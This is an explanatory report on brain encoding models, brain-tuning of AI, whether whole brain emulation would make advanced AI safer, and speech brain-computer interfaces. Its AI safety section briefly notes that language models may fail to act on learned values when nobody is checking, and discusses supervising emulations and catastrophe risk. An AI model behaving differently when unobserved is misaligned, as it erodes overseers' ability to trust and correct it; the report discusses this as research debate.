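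Brain activity involved in thinking is harder to predict than activity involved in seeing. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) compared TRIBE v2's predictions with brain scans of people answering questions about charts. The model received the charts but had no proper way to receive the questions, and its predictions matched the scans mainly in regions that handle perception. Anyone hoping to improve AI would be more interested in the activity involved in working out an answer, since AI can already read a chart.

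Some researchers are content to predict first and explain later. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), a neuroscientist who builds such models called this approach a bet on more data and on models whose inner workings researchers may not understand. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) puts funding for this approach in the tens of millions of dollars. Prediction without explanation may be fine for engineering, but it becomes a problem when researchers use a twin to ask what would happen if they changed the brain, which is one of Stanford's main goals.

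### Stanford's digital twin

Stanford plans to scan about 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours. The Transmitter reported that the money comes from the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, with more from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, and that Stanford would not disclose the amount. It also reported that questions remain about whether the project is scientifically useful and feasible.

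The project will use two kinds of scanner because neither is precise in both space and time. A powerful fMRI machine locates activity to about a millimetre, but it relies on changes in blood flow, which take several seconds. A helmet of magnetic sensors tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it only roughly. In the first of ten planned campaigns, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, then make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They will use the two scanners one after the other, so the model will have to combine responses recorded on different occasions.

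The boldest part of the plan is what Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute calls the super-resolution hypothesis. The team proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, and the volunteers' behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner records, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. A rough formula for the fMRI signal shows why this is difficult:

$$y_v(t) \approx \sum_{i \in v} \int_0^{\infty} h(\tau)\, x_i(t-\tau)\, d\tau$$

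The scanner adds up the activity $x_i$ of all the neurons in a patch $v$, and the slow response of the blood, $h$, blurs the total over time. If one neuron fires more and its neighbour fires less by the same amount, the signal doesn't change. TRIBE v2 has one point for about every 780,000 neurons in the cortex. Stanford's scans will be finer, but each measurement will still combine the activity of many thousands of neurons. The model could fill in plausible detail, but only invasive recordings could show whether that detail is correct.

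*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that language models adjusted to predict slow fMRI scans also became better at predicting faster recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. This is some evidence for a modest version of Stanford's hypothesis. But these electrodes, like fMRI, measure many neurons at once, so the result provides little evidence about single cells.

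Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, wants the model to show where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. Passive recordings are a poor basis for this. Suppose regions A and B are always active together because region C drives both. A model trained on these recordings could learn to predict B from A perfectly, but a doctor who stimulated A would see no change in B.

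A new model from another member of the Stanford team has this weakness. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, describes a network that predicts how changing the activity of one visual region would affect the others. Its predictions matched the correlations between regions in real scans better than a simpler model's did. But those scans were of people looking at pictures, and nobody had changed a region's activity to measure the effect on the others. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that, for brain models in general, passive recordings often can't determine the parameter values, so researchers need experiments that change activity directly.

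It is also unclear whether 14,000 hours will make the model much more accurate. TRIBE v2's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the hours of scanning per person, so each doubling of the hours added roughly the same amount of accuracy. The four people in that test had each spent about 67 hours in the scanner. Stanford plans about 140 hours per person, split between two machines, which is at most one more doubling, though better scanners and a much larger group should also help. In mid-November 2026 the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit anyone.

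### Does training on brain data improve AI?

Meta says that research like TRIBE could improve AI by using neuroscientific principles to guide its development. But TRIBE v2 processes films and language using AI models that had already been trained on ordinary video, sound and text. Training on brain scans enabled it to predict blood flow in the brain from those models' representations, but didn't make the models themselves more capable.

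A method called brain-tuning tries to pass knowledge from brain recordings to AI models. Researchers take a trained speech model, add a layer that predicts people's brain scans from the model's internal activity, and adjust the speech model itself to reduce the prediction errors. Then they remove the extra layer and test the speech model on ordinary tasks.

Because recordings are scarce, researchers often change only a small number of values. Moussa and Toneva used a standard shortcut that leaves each table of connection strengths $W$ alone and learns a small correction:

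$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and columns, it contains 589,824 values. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the correction can be specified with 24,576 values, about 4% as many.

*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports the most informative results. The brain-tuned models never did worse than the original on ordinary speech tasks, and they improved with more brain data. The experiment also had a good control, a copy of the speech model tuned on a language model instead of on brain recordings. With enough recordings, the model tuned on several people's brains matched but did not outperform this control.

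It is impressive that the speech model in the 2025 experiment could learn about as much from blurry scans of a few people as from a language model. *BrainWavLM* (2025) suggests that speech models learn about meaning from scans, since tuning another one on scans made its representations depend more on meaning. But using a language model costs almost nothing, and scanning people for hours is expensive. The first of these two speech models was also small and had previously learned from sound alone, so it had a lot to learn about meaning. A leading model of 2026 has already learned from far more text than any such speech model, so it would probably gain much less from scans.

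Research on vision has run into a similar problem. In 2019 Zhe Li, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained an image classifier to judge which pictures are alike in roughly the way a mouse's visual cortex does:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \big(S^{\text{network}}_{ij} - S^{\text{mouse}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the network when its similarity score $S_{ij}$ for pictures $i$ and $j$ differs from the mouse's. The resulting classifier performed better on noisy images and on images deliberately altered to cause errors. In 2023 members of the same group found that mouse-like networks rely more on coarse shapes than on fine detail, which probably explains the improvement. Blurring the images first also made ordinary classifiers more robust, so engineers could apply what the mouse data had revealed without using the data itself.

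Predicted brain activity might also serve as an inexpensive measure of what people find interesting, which could help train systems that make or recommend videos. However, *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) found that the overall strength of the response predicted by TRIBE did not indicate which moments viewers rewatch. Overall strength is a crude measure, so a subtler one might work.

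### How much could more recordings add?

The amount of brain data available is tiny compared with the trillions of words that language models learn from. *Open-fMIND* pooled 322 public collections of fMRI scans and got 6,044 hours. The last column of the table shows how many words a person would hear in the same time at 150 words a minute.

| Recordings | People | Hours | Words heard in that time |
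|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE v2, main training | 25 | 452 | 4 million |
| TRIBE v2, including tests | 720 | 1,118 | 10 million |
| Open-fMIND | 11,379 | 6,044 | 54 million |
| Stanford's plan | About 100 | 14,000 | 126 million |

The comparison with text slightly understates the amount of brain data, because a scanner produces thousands of numbers every second. However, many of those numbers are noisy or almost the same as neighbouring ones.

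The best argument for collecting more recordings is that brain activity may contain information that people don't write down. In distillation, a network can learn more from another network's internal signals than from its answers alone. Similarly, two people who write down the same answer may have reached it in different ways. If scans could show the difference, an AI model might learn from them how people reason as well as what they conclude. But today's scans are probably too blurred for that, and AI can already learn from an enormous number of written explanations.

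Recordings would be more valuable for abilities that AI still lacks and people can't easily put into words, such as skilled movement or steady improvement at a job over several weeks. Most existing data are a poor match because they come from people lying still and watching films. Newer projects partly address this. Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) announced a $15 million programme, funded by Meta, in which nine teams will record people playing interactive games and solving problems. Stanford's helmet allows more natural movement than older magnetic scanners do. Researchers could test whether such data help by tuning one copy of an AI model on the brain recordings and another on video of the same people doing the same tasks. The copy tuned on brain recordings would have to perform better by enough to justify the cost of the scanner.

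## Would brain emulation research make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

At its present scale, emulation research will probably make little difference to how safe advanced AI is. A faithful copy of a trustworthy person might be safer than an unfamiliar kind of AI, but it will probably arrive too late to help unless the world pauses AI development. The main danger is that researchers will find out how brains learn, long before they can copy one, and that AI developers will use the discovery. This danger looks smaller than it did ten years ago, because AI has become very capable without that knowledge.

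### Why copy a person?

People who worry about advanced AI mostly worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI act on human values even when it is more capable than the people in charge of it. An emulation seems to avoid much of this problem, because a copy of a kind person should start out kind without anyone having to define kindness.

In May 2023 about thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to consider whether brain emulation could be a practical strategy for making advanced AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gives three conditions for it to work: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a lot, and that effort must not create other serious risks. The participants hoped that emulated people could help to supervise AI on a large scale, provide some of the human feedback that developers use in training,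 and work on alignment themselves.

Some supporters also argue that a developer could ask an emulated person to approve every important decision an AI made, and that a world with emulated workers would have less need for AI. Both arguments assume that emulations are cheap. Running one on current hardware would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, so a developer would ask a living person instead.

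The strategy also depends on who gets copied. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) expects the first people chosen to be more ethical than average, because the public would debate the choice and few people would want to copy someone much less ethical than themselves. He admits this might not last. In Robin Hanson's imagined economy of emulated workers, employers copy whoever is most profitable.

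A more basic problem is that the generic emulation Schons expects to come first would not be a copy of any particular person, trusted or not. Eth places a generic human brain between a true emulation and brain-inspired AI, which he considers much less safe.

### How accurate would the copy have to be?

Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why emulations might be safer than other AI, but he had doubts about all of them. The table is based on *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of his book.

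| Possible advantage | Bostrom's doubt |
|---|---|
| People already know a lot about how human minds behave | They know much less about how a modified one would behave, and engineers could design other AI to be understandable |
| Emulations would inherit human values | This might take a more accurate copy than useful work does, and people are often not very nice |
| The rise to superhuman ability might be slower | It might not be, and a slow rise makes it more likely that several rival groups end up with powerful systems |

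The most serious doubt is about accuracy. Eth thinks that small mistakes would be tolerable because brains are resilient, and that psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. According to a much less optimistic 2026 analysis of emulation as a safety strategy, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might turn out "effectively drunk or insane", since even common drugs can alter memory and mood.

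Both could be right, because a person's abilities may well survive errors that alter their judgement or temperament. That combination would be the worst for this purpose, since the copy would seem competent enough to be given responsibility but would no longer be the person its makers had trusted.

Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an emulation might behave less morally than the original because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. Bostrom was concerned that making emulations more intelligent could corrupt their motives, and suggested trying each enhancement on a few copies while unenhanced copies watched for changes. Several layers of supervisors could watch one another. If each layer had half as many members as the one below, the extra cost would stay below

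$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

times the cost of the workers, so supervision would at most double the bill. The scheme is only as good as its tests, though, and nobody could check in advance that a test designed for human-level minds would work on cleverer ones.

Testing an emulation would also mean experimenting on something very like a person. Robert Long told the Foresight workshop that emulations are an easy case for moral consideration because they have so much in common with people. Bostrom proposed using volunteers who could withdraw at any time, which would be fairer but would make the system harder to control.

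### Why brain-inspired AI might come first

Emulation and brain-inspired AI need much of the same research, so an attempt to build one may produce the other. According to Eth, Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three main routes to AGI. He was less sure whether emulation or ordinary AI was safer, but leaned towards ordinary AI.

The reasoning is that engineers could, in principle, give ordinary AI a clear design and clear goals. An emulation would be far messier inside but would have compassion and other human restraints. Brain-inspired AI could be messy too, but lack those restraints. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls as AI becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it nears a faithful copy.

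Bostrom leaned towards ordinary AI because he expected it to overtake emulations eventually. The world would then go through two dangerous changes instead of one. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is $r$ if ordinary AI comes first. If emulations come first, they bring a risk $e$ of their own, followed by a risk $r'$ when ordinary AI arrives later. Emulation first is safer only if

$$1 - (1-e)(1-r') < r$$

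For example, if $r$ is 30% and $e$ is 5%, emulations would have to reduce the later risk to below about 26%. Eth is not sure that even a team of clever, careful emulations could build ordinary AGI safely, but he thinks they would have a better chance than living researchers, partly because they would have far more time to think. This reason relies on Hanson's estimate that emulations would think about 1,000 times faster than people. Five times is a more realistic limit for today's hardware, so emulations would gain much less thinking time.

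The calculation also assumes that the attempt succeeds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the total risk is 20% if emulation comes first, 30% if ordinary AI does and 50% if brain-inspired AI does. If a big push for emulation would lead to either emulation or brain-inspired AI, it would reduce the risk only if the chance of getting brain-inspired AI was below one in three. Much of the disagreement is about how likely such a push is to produce brain-inspired AI instead of emulation.

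Estimates so far have been rough. The Singularity Institute (now MIRI) published a short report on a two-day workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. A LessWrong discussion, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, quotes the report's estimate of "a roughly 14% chance of win" if ordinary AI came first. Despite these poor odds, the group's best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation, mainly because doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner.

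*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) describes an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. The two results don't conflict, since someone can think emulation would be safer and still think working towards it is a mistake. The 2011 report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the group made its estimates, which also predate the rise of modern AI, so the 14% is mostly useful as a record of how pessimistic some people already were.

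### The case that emulation research is harmful

The critic who warned that AI developers could exploit partial emulations agrees that a complete one would be very useful for safety. But researchers have to get there in stages. Some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so for many years researchers will be able to emulate some of what makes people intelligent but not the whole person. AI developers are better than neuroscientists at turning these partial emulations into products. On this view, research that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and most projects will end in that range.

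A large secret project might avoid this by releasing nothing until it had a complete emulation, but the critic doubts that anyone could keep so much research secret for so long. Another way to avoid it would be to build only a frozen emulation and never study plasticity, but a mind that stays human for a minute or so and can't learn would be about as useful as existing language models.

Another problem arises when researchers can't measure something in the brain and train an artificial network to fill the gap. Training finds a solution that works, but it may not be the one the brain uses. The emulation could behave like a person for half a minute and then become steadily less human as its artificial parts learned differently from a brain.

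Some supporters of emulation are already considering such shortcuts. One group at the Foresight workshop proposed spending around $10 million to record video and audio of a mouse's whole life, train a network to behave like the mouse, and check the network against a scan of the mouse's brain. *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) mentions a $1 million prize for progress on "lo-fi emulations" and $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that might make AI safer. Cheaper and rougher methods make emulation more likely to arrive in time, but they weaken the reason to expect it to be safe.

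AI has borrowed little from brain research recently, which is a reason to doubt that emulation research would make AI more dangerous. The critic replies that neuroscience is not yet advanced enough to be useful. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test before the harm has happened. The critic also says that a company, Flourish, has $500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm. If so, people with no interest in emulation could make a dangerous discovery, and stopping emulation research would not prevent it.

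### Brain maps and better probes

Some kinds of emulation research are riskier than others. One AI safety researcher argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's connections is much safer than working out how the brain learns. In an artificial neural network, the trained connection strengths reveal little about the algorithm that set them. Similarly, a map of the cortex would mostly show what one brain had learned.

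Maps would be more informative about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie deep in the brain and contain hundreds of specialised circuits. These circuits help control drives such as hunger and, the researcher believes, human social instincts. If engineers understood the circuits behind compassion before anyone copied the cortex's learning algorithm, they might be able to build something similar into AI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a related proposal to start an AI with the basic values that all mammals share and let it learn the details from human behaviour.

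This defence of connectomics is good but incomplete. Networks with a fly's wiring have sometimes learned better than networks with shuffled wiring, so a map may contain a few tricks that AI developers could use. More importantly, an emulation needs the rules of plasticity, which are the brain's learning algorithm. The researcher accepts this and expects brain-like AGI to come before emulation, but hopes that emulation might follow soon afterwards if complete human maps already exist by then.

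Eth recommends a different tool, nanoscale neural probes, which are hypothetical devices small enough to record what happens inside synapses throughout a living brain. He thinks emulation is unlikely to succeed without them because so much of the brain's processing takes place inside cells. Brain-inspired AI needs only general principles and could probably manage without the probes, so inventing them would help emulation more.

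Eth adds that probes could be worthwhile even if they sped up both emulation and brain-inspired AI. The two use similar science and would probably arrive close together, with ordinary AI arriving much earlier or later. A small speed-up is therefore more likely to change which of the two comes first than whether either comes before ordinary AI. The logic is sound, but probes that could record synapses changing in a living brain would also be the best tool yet for discovering how the brain learns. Eth's argument therefore works only if emulation researchers could use that knowledge before AI companies did.

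### If the world paused AI

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that participants in a recent workshop rated emulation as potentially the most valuable way for neuroscience to make AI safer, but also the least feasible. According to the 2026 analysis, emulation is hard to achieve, and its value is doubtful because it will probably arrive after AGI, when developers will already have made the most important decisions about AI. It might matter much only if governments saw the danger and paused AI for long enough to build emulations and use them.

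*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a similar future. AI causes a series of catastrophes in the 2030s, governments ban any AI more advanced than the leading system of 2030, and researchers turn to emulation. Some people in the story feel reassured because humanity has mostly succeeded in teaching human brains to share human values, but those brains belonged to people who had parents and childhoods and could not copy themselves.

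The 2026 analysis estimates the benefit of spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI. It assumes that emulations would take $T = 12$ months to build after AGI arrives, and that the spending would shorten this by $\Delta = 0.3$ months. The saving is small because AI would quickly redo most of the earlier work. Even the next 20 years of progress in the field might save only three months.

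Those 0.3 months matter only if the pause collapses in the short interval between the earlier and later completion dates. If the pause has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, the probability of this is about

$$V \approx h\,\Delta\, e^{-hT}$$

This is highest when the pause lasts 12 months on average, and even then it is only 0.9%. The analysis uses 0.3% as a more typical value, then multiplies it by two guesses:

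| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the saved time makes the difference | 0.3% |
| Chance of a world that pauses AI and where emulations are useful | 1% |
| Reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe if they arrive in time | 10 percentage points |

The product is $3 \times 10^{-6}$, or about a 1 in 330,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

The 0.3% depends only weakly on the assumed average length of a pause. The formula gives between 0.2% and 0.9% for averages from three months to ten years. The 1% is much less certain, and raising it to 10% would make the whole benefit ten times larger.

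The 12-month figure is the most questionable, because it depends on superintelligent AI helping to build the emulation. A pause might well stop AI before it became that capable. Emulation could then take decades, and the pause would have to last as long. In that case, research done now would matter more, because no superintelligence would replace it. Saving six months out of 20 years would give the same 0.9% at best, and $100 million might save more than that, since it is several times what the field currently receives in a year. But a 20-year pause is much less plausible than a one-year pause.

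The calculation also leaves out any harm, such as the 0.8 days by which the same analysis expects the $100 million to bring advanced AI forward. Suppose that each extra year of preparation reduces the risk of catastrophe by $k$. The harm is then larger than the benefit if

$$k \times \frac{0.8}{365} > 3 \times 10^{-6}, \qquad \text{or } k > 0.14 \text{ percentage points}$$

Anyone worried enough about AI to want emulations as a defence probably thinks an extra year is worth more than that. On these figures, the research would do slightly more harm than good. But the most likely value for the acceleration is zero, so the figures don't show whether the research is good or bad, though they suggest its effect is tiny either way.

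### AI took a different route

Most of these arguments date from before large language models, which don't fit Bostrom's three routes neatly. Eth asked in 2017 how anyone could explain fairness or happiness to a machine. Language models have since learned a great deal about both from human writing. AI therefore no longer needs a copied brain to learn what people value, and emulations have lost that part of their advantage. It is still difficult to make sure that language models act on what they have learned, especially when nobody is checking.

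Language models and emulations are more closely matched on trust. The 2026 analysis argues that researchers can inspect and test a language model far more thoroughly than a person, and will have put much more work into making it safe. That is true, although the methods are still imperfect. Researchers could also inspect an emulation in complete detail, but they would have much less practice at it and would first have to show that the copy was accurate.

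Bostrom's ranking now looks less useful. He ranked brain-inspired AI as the most dangerous because it would be messy and hard to align, but language models are also messy, since their abilities come from training and nobody designed most of their inner workings. Brain-inspired AI may therefore be no more dangerous than what companies already build, and it is unlikely to arrive first. The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad noted that people still know very little about how to build brain-inspired systems.

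The remaining, narrower danger is that emulation researchers might discover how brains learn continually from experience, which current AI still does poorly. AI companies might be able to use that discovery within months, while a human emulation was still decades away. This would be a particular problem during a pause in AI development, when the case for supporting emulation research would be strongest. A ban on training larger models might do little to stop someone from building a more capable AI with a learning rule taken from the brain, so governments that exempted emulation research from the pause would also have to control who could see its results on plasticity.

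## How do computers read from and write to a living brain?

Most implants read a brain by recording the electrical activity of some of its neurons, and an AI model then decodes what the person is trying to say or do. Writing to the brain usually means sending small pulses of current into it. Reading has improved quickly. One man who can no longer speak intelligibly has used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, communicating at an average of 56 words a minute. Writing to the brain can restore useful hearing and reduce tremors, but it is much less precise than reading. Both reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

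### Where the sensors go

The best place to record a neuron is right beside it, because electrical signals mix as they spread through tissue, and bone blurs them further. More precise recordings therefore tend to require riskier surgery.

| Sensors | What each one picks up | Area covered | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the scalp | Combined activity of millions of neurons | Most of the cortex, blurred | None |
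| In a vein | Combined activity of many neurons, through the vessel wall | Cortex beside a large vein | Catheter through the neck |
| On the brain's surface | Combined activity of thousands of neurons or more | Several centimetres | Opening the skull |
| In the tissue | One or a few neurons | A few millimetres per array | Opening the skull and piercing the brain |
| Ultrasound | Changes in blood flow, to about a tenth of a millimetre | Several centimetres, including deep tissue | Usually a window in the skull |

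Scalp recordings, known as EEG, are good enough for choosing from a menu. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) describes a common spelling method in which every letter on a screen flickers at its own rate. Activity in the visual cortex matches the rate of the letter the user is looking at, so the computer can identify that letter. The method is slow and only works for people who can still control their eyes.

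Electrodes in the brain tissue give the most detailed signals. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the five-hour operation on the man who later used his implant at home. Surgeons opened a 5-centimetre square in his skull and used an air-powered tool to push four arrays into his cortex. Each array is 3.2 millimetres wide and has 64 electrodes that reach 1.5 millimetres deep. The four arrays cover about 41 square millimetres, or roughly 0.02% of the cortex's surface.

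The Stentrode, made by Synchron, an American company with Australian origins, can be implanted without opening the skull. It is a mesh tube carrying electrodes. Doctors guide it up through the jugular vein to a vein near the motor cortex (the part of the cortex that controls movement), where it springs open against the vein wall. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports that ten people have received the first version and that one has had it for more than five years. In the first four recipients, doctors found no blocked veins over 12 months, and the device stayed in place. However, the electrodes can go only where there is a suitable vein. A study of all ten recipients found stronger signals in people whose electrodes covered more of the motor cortex.

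Ultrasound is at an earlier stage. Like fMRI, it tracks slow changes in blood flow, and the skull distorts the signal. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found studies that use ultrasound to map language areas or test feasibility, but no established way to decode what someone is saying from ultrasound.

It is too early to rank the implants by safety. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reports that the patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term monitoring is incomplete. Inserting a device by catheter is less invasive than opening the skull, but a device that stays in a vein for decades has its own risks.

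### From attempted speech to words

The man in the home study has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles. His brain still sends commands to his lips, tongue and jaw, but the muscles can't carry them out properly. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, explain how their system turns those commands into text:

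1. **Recording.** The 256 electrodes each measure voltage 30,000 times a second. For each electrode, software counts the spikes and measures the strength of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur. This produces 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
2. **Estimating sounds.** Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network gives a probability for each of the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English, for silence, and for a "blank" that means no new sound. Software merges repeated sounds and drops the blanks, so B, B, blank, A, T, T becomes "bat".
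3. **Choosing words.** A language model with a vocabulary of 125,000 words finds the likeliest words for these sounds and displays them as he speaks.
4. **Finishing the sentence.** When he stops, larger language models compare the best candidate sentences and pick one. This typically takes just under two seconds. The computer can then read the sentence aloud in an imitation of his old voice.

In simplified form, the system looks for the word sequence $W$ with the highest score:

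$$\text{score}(W) = \log P_{\text{brain}}(W) + \lambda \log P_{\text{language}}(W)$$

$P_{\text{brain}}$ measures how well the words fit the neural network's phoneme probabilities, $P_{\text{language}}$ measures how plausible they are as English, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the language model. Suppose a person tries to say "bat", but "pat" fits the brain signal slightly better, by 60% to 40%. This is a typical mistake, because the lips make P and B in almost the same way. If the previous word was "baseball", "bat" might be 50 times as likely as "pat" under the language model. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined odds are then about 33 to 1 for "bat".

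Training is difficult because nobody can tell exactly when a person who can't speak clearly is attempting each sound. The researchers show the participant a sentence, ask him to say it, and train the network to assign a high probability to the right phonemes in the right order, regardless of their timing. They also train it on sentences from his own conversations that he has marked as correct.

The decoder mostly reads plans for movement. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier trial in which researchers put two arrays in a region that controls the face and mouth, and two in part of Broca's area, which textbooks link to producing speech. Signals from the first pair could be used to distinguish 50 words with 94% accuracy, but signals from the second pair contained almost no information about what the participant was trying to say.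 When she tried to make sounds that use similar mouth movements, her neural activity was also similar, years after she had become paralysed.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the brain signal?

Willett's trial shows the division of labour well because it reports errors before and after the language model. The neural network alone got 19.7% of phonemes wrong. If a typical word has three phonemes and the errors are independent, the share of words with no mistake would be

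$$(1 - 0.197)^3 \approx 52\%$$

So without a language model, about half the words would contain an error. Using one reduced the share of wrong words to 23.8%, and a better language model, applied later to the same recordings, reduced it to 17.4%.

Limiting the vocabulary to 50 words had an even larger effect. The network got slightly more phonemes wrong in that test (21.4%), but only 9.1% of words, because there were so few words to choose from. A low word error rate therefore means little without knowing the size of the vocabulary.

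Other studies show the same pattern. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* (2025), a decoder got 61.5% of Mandarin characters right from the neural signal alone and 73.1% with a simple language model. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026), a decoder with no language model got 23.8% of letters wrong on a standard set of recordings. Large language models add less when the decoder already uses a simpler one. In *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026), using a large language model to re-rank the candidate sentences reduced word errors only from 22.9% to 20.6%.

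Better reading of the neural signal matters too. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) reduced the phoneme error rate to 14.3% with a newer type of neural network. The network's word error rate was still higher than the 5.77% achieved by the best system it was compared with, which relied on heavy language-model processing.

A language model has no access to what the person meant, so it replaces unclear signals with plausible words. This makes the remaining mistakes harder for a listener to notice. For example, the man in the home study rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only "mostly correct".

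Some systems turn brain activity directly into sound instead of text, which keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. In 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues did this for the same man with a delay of about a fortieth of a second. Listeners understood almost 60% of the words, far fewer than with the text system but many more than when he spoke unaided.

### The main speech trials

In 2023 the best speech implants got about a quarter of words wrong. The table's results for a trial with electrodes on the brain's surface come from *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

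| Trial | People | Electrodes | Words a minute | Words wrong | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 128 used for decoding | 62 | 23.8% | 5 test days |
| Surface electrodes, 2023 | 1 | 253 | 78 | 25.5%, with 1,024 words | At least 13 days of training |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.5% | 8 months |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | The same man | 256 | 56 at home, about 31 in tests | 0.8% in the best tests | Nearly 2 years |

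The last row combines two situations. The man achieved more than 99% accuracy when he read sentences from a screen and tried to say them aloud, at about 31 words a minute. At home he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which is faster and less tiring but harder to decode. In tests of silent speech, 3.5% of words were wrong at about 50 words a minute. He used the system for 183,060 sentences at home and rated 53% of them as exactly right. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly right (at least about two-thirds of the words correct).

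That is still a large improvement for him. With his previous methods, a head-operated mouse and helpers who could interpret his speech, he communicated at six or seven words a minute. He has kept a full-time job with the implant. But this result comes from one person, and the system needs a cart of computers, cables attached to his head and about 20 minutes of setup each day.

The same electrodes let him move a cursor by imagining hand movements. With small targets, he conveyed 2.9 bits of information a second this way, compared with 0.8 using an eye tracker. With large buttons, the eye tracker was better, at 2.6 bits a second compared with 1.7 for the electrodes, and it needs no surgery.

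Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, is harder to decode. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, a 2025 study, asked three people to imagine saying sentences without trying to move. With a 50-word vocabulary, the system got 14 to 33% of words wrong. For the two people who also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 26 to 54% wrong. The researchers chose the sentences, so the task was far from reading spontaneous thoughts. Decoding inner speech would mainly help people who find attempting to speak exhausting.

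### The companies

University teams ran most of the trials above. Several companies are now trying to turn similar technology into products that doctors can prescribe.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses a robot to insert flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes. More than 30 people have received the implant. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin LINK, a trial for people with ALS. Neuralink calls it the first US "pivotal" trial of an implantable brain-computer interface, meaning a trial designed to provide the main evidence for approval. The implant remains experimental, and the company has not announced how many people will take part (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Most participants so far have controlled computers, but in July 2026 Neuralink showed one steering an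 electric wheelchair. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese business site, describes the demonstration as evidence that the technology is feasible, but says it has yet to be proven safe and reliable.

Paradromics has only just started human trials. Its fully implanted device records single neurons and transmits through the skin, so it doesn't need the cables used in Card's system. The first long-term recipient, a Michigan woman in her sixties, received the implant in June 2026. Paradromics reported that by September she could choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. The company quotes sentences that the system decoded perfectly, but a few chosen examples don't show how accurate it usually is. In October the FDA allowed Paradromics to recruit participants from anywhere in the country, through three hospitals.

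In June, Synchron was preparing a pivotal trial for 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). In November it stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation device because of a problem with the wire between the electrodes and the implanted electronics. Huxiu reports that the company had found no safety hazard and that the FDA had not ordered the pause. AI can't fix this kind of fault, and it can only partly make up for a weak signal.

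Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that lies on the brain's surface. In April 2025 the FDA cleared it for use for up to 30 days, which suits monitoring during surgery and short studies but not permanent use at home. In China, Neuracle has developed an implant with eight electrodes, which sit on the membrane around the brain. It helps people with paralysed hands control an air-powered glove. Because the electrodes don't touch the brain, this is a sensible compromise for someone who needs only a few commands, but eight would be far too few for fluent speech.

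### Writing to the brain

Today's speech implants only read signals from the brain, as *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) points out. Devices that send signals into the brain are much older and have helped far more people.

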